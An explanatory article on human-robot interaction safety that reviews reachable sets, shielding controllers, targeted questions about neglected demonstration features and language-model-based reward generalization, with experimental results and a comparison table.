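A robot needs time to notice that its human model is wrong. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a person wasn't following its model. In a simulated bookstore, this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. A person walking at 1 metre per second would cover between 0.9 and 2.7 metres in that time.

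A robot can avoid this delay by planning for every movement she could physically make. Her forward reachable set contains every place she could get to by a given time, based on limits such as her top speed. A robot that stays outside this set won't collide with her, whatever her goals are, as long as the limits are correct.

These sets grow quickly. At 1 metre per second, someone in the middle of the quadcopter's 3.66-metre-square test area can reach any point in it within 2.6 seconds. A robot that has to stay in the area and plans more than 2.6 seconds ahead will find no safe path. It may then freeze, but standing still isn't safe by the same standard, because the person could walk into it. In one of Bajcsy's examples, the worst-case planner had to leave the area. In another, an automated car gave up merging even though the simulated driver behind it tended to cooperate.

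A robot can be less cautious if it only has to preserve its ability to escape. *HumanHalo* (2025) describes a method for drones that compares the positions the drone could reach with the positions the person's body could reach. If the person could reach every position the drone could, no move is safe against everything the person might do. The method therefore requires the drone to have at least one reachable position that the person can't reach, but it doesn't require the drone's whole path to stay out of the person's reach. For predictions more than one step ahead, it checks each shape in its model of the body separately. This makes the check less strict, because the drone may be able to escape each shape even when the shapes together cover every position it could reach.

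Bajcsy also describes a compromise that uses the learned model only to exclude very unlikely actions and treats all the others as equally possible. In the kitchen example, turning left has a probability of 0.018 even when $\beta = 2$. The robot has to allow for the turn if the exclusion threshold is 0.01, but at 0.02 it ignores the turn and may pass too close. A small change in this setting can therefore remove the protection.

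Another method in the thesis starts from all the states in which a car might be unable to avoid a collision. It shrinks this set while the other driver cooperates as the model predicts, and restores the full set when she stops. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also uses confidence in the model to update the set of places a person could reach. Both methods let the robot move more freely, but they also depend on noticing the model's error in time.

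### Keeping a safe fallback available

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, don't require the robot to predict what a person will normally do. They assume only that she will help to avoid an accident when necessary. Their shield checks each action that the robot's usual controller proposes:

1. It calculates the state that the action would lead to.
2. From there, it assumes that the robot brakes and that the person responds in any way within a specified range. It calculates a set of states large enough to include every possible result.
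3. If no state in the set involves a collision and both parties come to rest, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it brakes.

Braking is safe at that point because the previous action passed the same check. The shield works with any controller, including one that ignores people.

Inala and colleagues prove that collisions are impossible if the robot and the person both start at rest in a safe state and the person meets certain conditions. She must avoid an accident whenever she can, and she must allow for the possibility that the robot will brake. If she can't be sure of avoiding an accident, she must respond within a specified range, which in the experiments meant slowing down at a rate between 0.5 and 1 while steering up to 18 degrees to either side.

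Suppose the kitchen robot and a person are heading straight towards each other, each at 1 metre per second. The robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. If she slows down half as quickly, she needs 1 metre, and a gap of 1.5 metres is enough. If the designers assumed nothing about her, no gap would be enough, because she could keep walking until she reached the stationary robot. But if they wrongly assume she can stop as quickly as the robot, the shield will allow a gap of 1.2 metres, and the two will collide.

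The researchers tested the shield in simulations of merging, crossing an intersection and turning across oncoming traffic. They added it to an aggressive controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal. In 100 simulations per setting, the shielded car never collided with simulated people and took only slightly longer than the unshielded one. A conventional controller that predicted people's positions from their current speed was much slower than the shielded car and still had some collisions.

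With 18 real users, who controlled the other car from a keyboard, the shielded car was still faster than the one with the conventional controller but somewhat less safe. Since the proof rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, some users evidently didn't behave as assumed. Inala and colleagues had chosen the most aggressive shield settings that kept simulated people safe, and had encouraged the real users to reach their goal first while prioritizing safety. They suggest more conservative settings based on data from real drivers. These would allow for people who brake late but make the robot stop more often.

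The fallback has to suit the situation. A car that brakes in an intersection blocks it, so the researchers tested a version that drives clear before stopping. It took slightly longer but never stopped in the intersection, and it remained safe with simulated people. A kitchen robot would need a similar rule for doorways.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A shield can prevent a collision, but it doesn't correct the robot's idea of what people want. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for finding gaps in people's demonstrations and asking about them. If a demonstrator always holds a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at very different distances, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

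Their method, ASQ, first uses a language model to remove features that are irrelevant to the task. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulations in which demonstrators either did or didn't pay attention to that feature. The robot tells the person what it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it gives each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was probably paying attention to it.

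In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more in response to its questions. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. It helped less when the neglected feature was height above the table, because those demonstrations sometimes scored well on height anyway.

Merker and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received an explanation that named the neglected feature, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or got no guidance. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 after explanations, but got worse by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. Explanations worked significantly better than both alternatives ($p < .001$).

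That comparison combines two effects, because only the explanation condition used the special weighting. Without the weighting, demonstrations after explanations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers reply that the weighting is justified only when the robot knows what people were attending to, and most participants reported concentrating on the feature the robot named. So the study supports the complete method, but it doesn't establish that explanations produce better demonstrations.

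The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether ASQ can find gaps in real people's demonstrations. Participants also knew in advance that all the features mattered. In a kitchen, someone might not care about the laptop, and Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether an uncertain feature matters. Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

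### Adapting a reward to new objects

A reward that works in one kitchen can fail in another because it refers to the wrong things. For example, someone who shows a robot how to keep coffee away from a laptop may want it to keep all liquids away from all electronics. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer this broader intention. The model compares the person's demonstrations with other paths through the same scenes and describes in words what the person seems to want. When the robot meets a new object, the model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. Without changing the learned reward, the robot then treats a relevant object as the corresponding object from training and any other object as irrelevant.

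The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the adapted reward scored the person's preferred path higher than an alternative. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and putting things into a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with a language model that received no inferred intention. When the person wanted to pack art supplies, matching by appearance or wording wrongly matched a toothbrush to a paintbrush, whereas GIFT correctly classed modelling clay as an art supply. In tests with a real Franka arm, GIFT also gave high scores to packing the clay and to storing a phone with other valuables.

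GIFT can spread an error as easily as a correct lesson. Suppose people in the kitchen steer the robot away from colleagues while it carries coffee, because its fast arm frightens them. The language model may infer that they want to keep hot drinks away from people. When the robot later carries an empty plate, it would then treat the plate as irrelevant and pass close to people. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or abstain when its confidence is low, and that language models vary in how broadly they describe an intention. Their experiments also gave the system written descriptions of the objects, which a real robot would have to produce from its cameras.

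### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | What triggers it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating confidence in predictions | Movements that the model considers unlikely | Unknown goals and obstacles | Sudden movements that leave no time to react |
| Testing whether any reward explains a correction | Corrections that look inefficient | Features missing from the reward | Missing features that are correlated with measured ones |
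| Reachable sets | Any overlap with places she could reach | Every movement within the assumed limits | Harm without contact |
| Shielding | Actions after which braking may not be enough | Dangerous actions from any controller | People who don't respond as assumed, and harm without contact |
| Targeted questions | Features that vary widely between demonstrations | Features that people neglected to demonstrate | Features that the robot doesn't measure |
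| GIFT | Unfamiliar objects | Rewards that are tied to particular training objects | Wrong guesses about people's intentions |

Reachable sets and shields constrain the robot's actions, so they can prevent a collision even when the objective is wrong. Updating confidence in the human model improves predictions and often lets the robot work efficiently, but the robot still needs a reachable set or shield for human movements that are too fast for the update, and none of the three methods corrects the reward.

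Surprise reveals when a human model predicts behavior badly, but not when it predicts behavior well and misreads what people value. Suppose the model predicts that a person will step back from the fast kitchen robot 95% of the time, and she does. She may be frightened or just politely making room, and more deliveries won't show which. The shield doesn't intervene because the robot never touches her. To find out whether she is frightened, someone has to ask her about the fast approach or let her compare it with a slower one.
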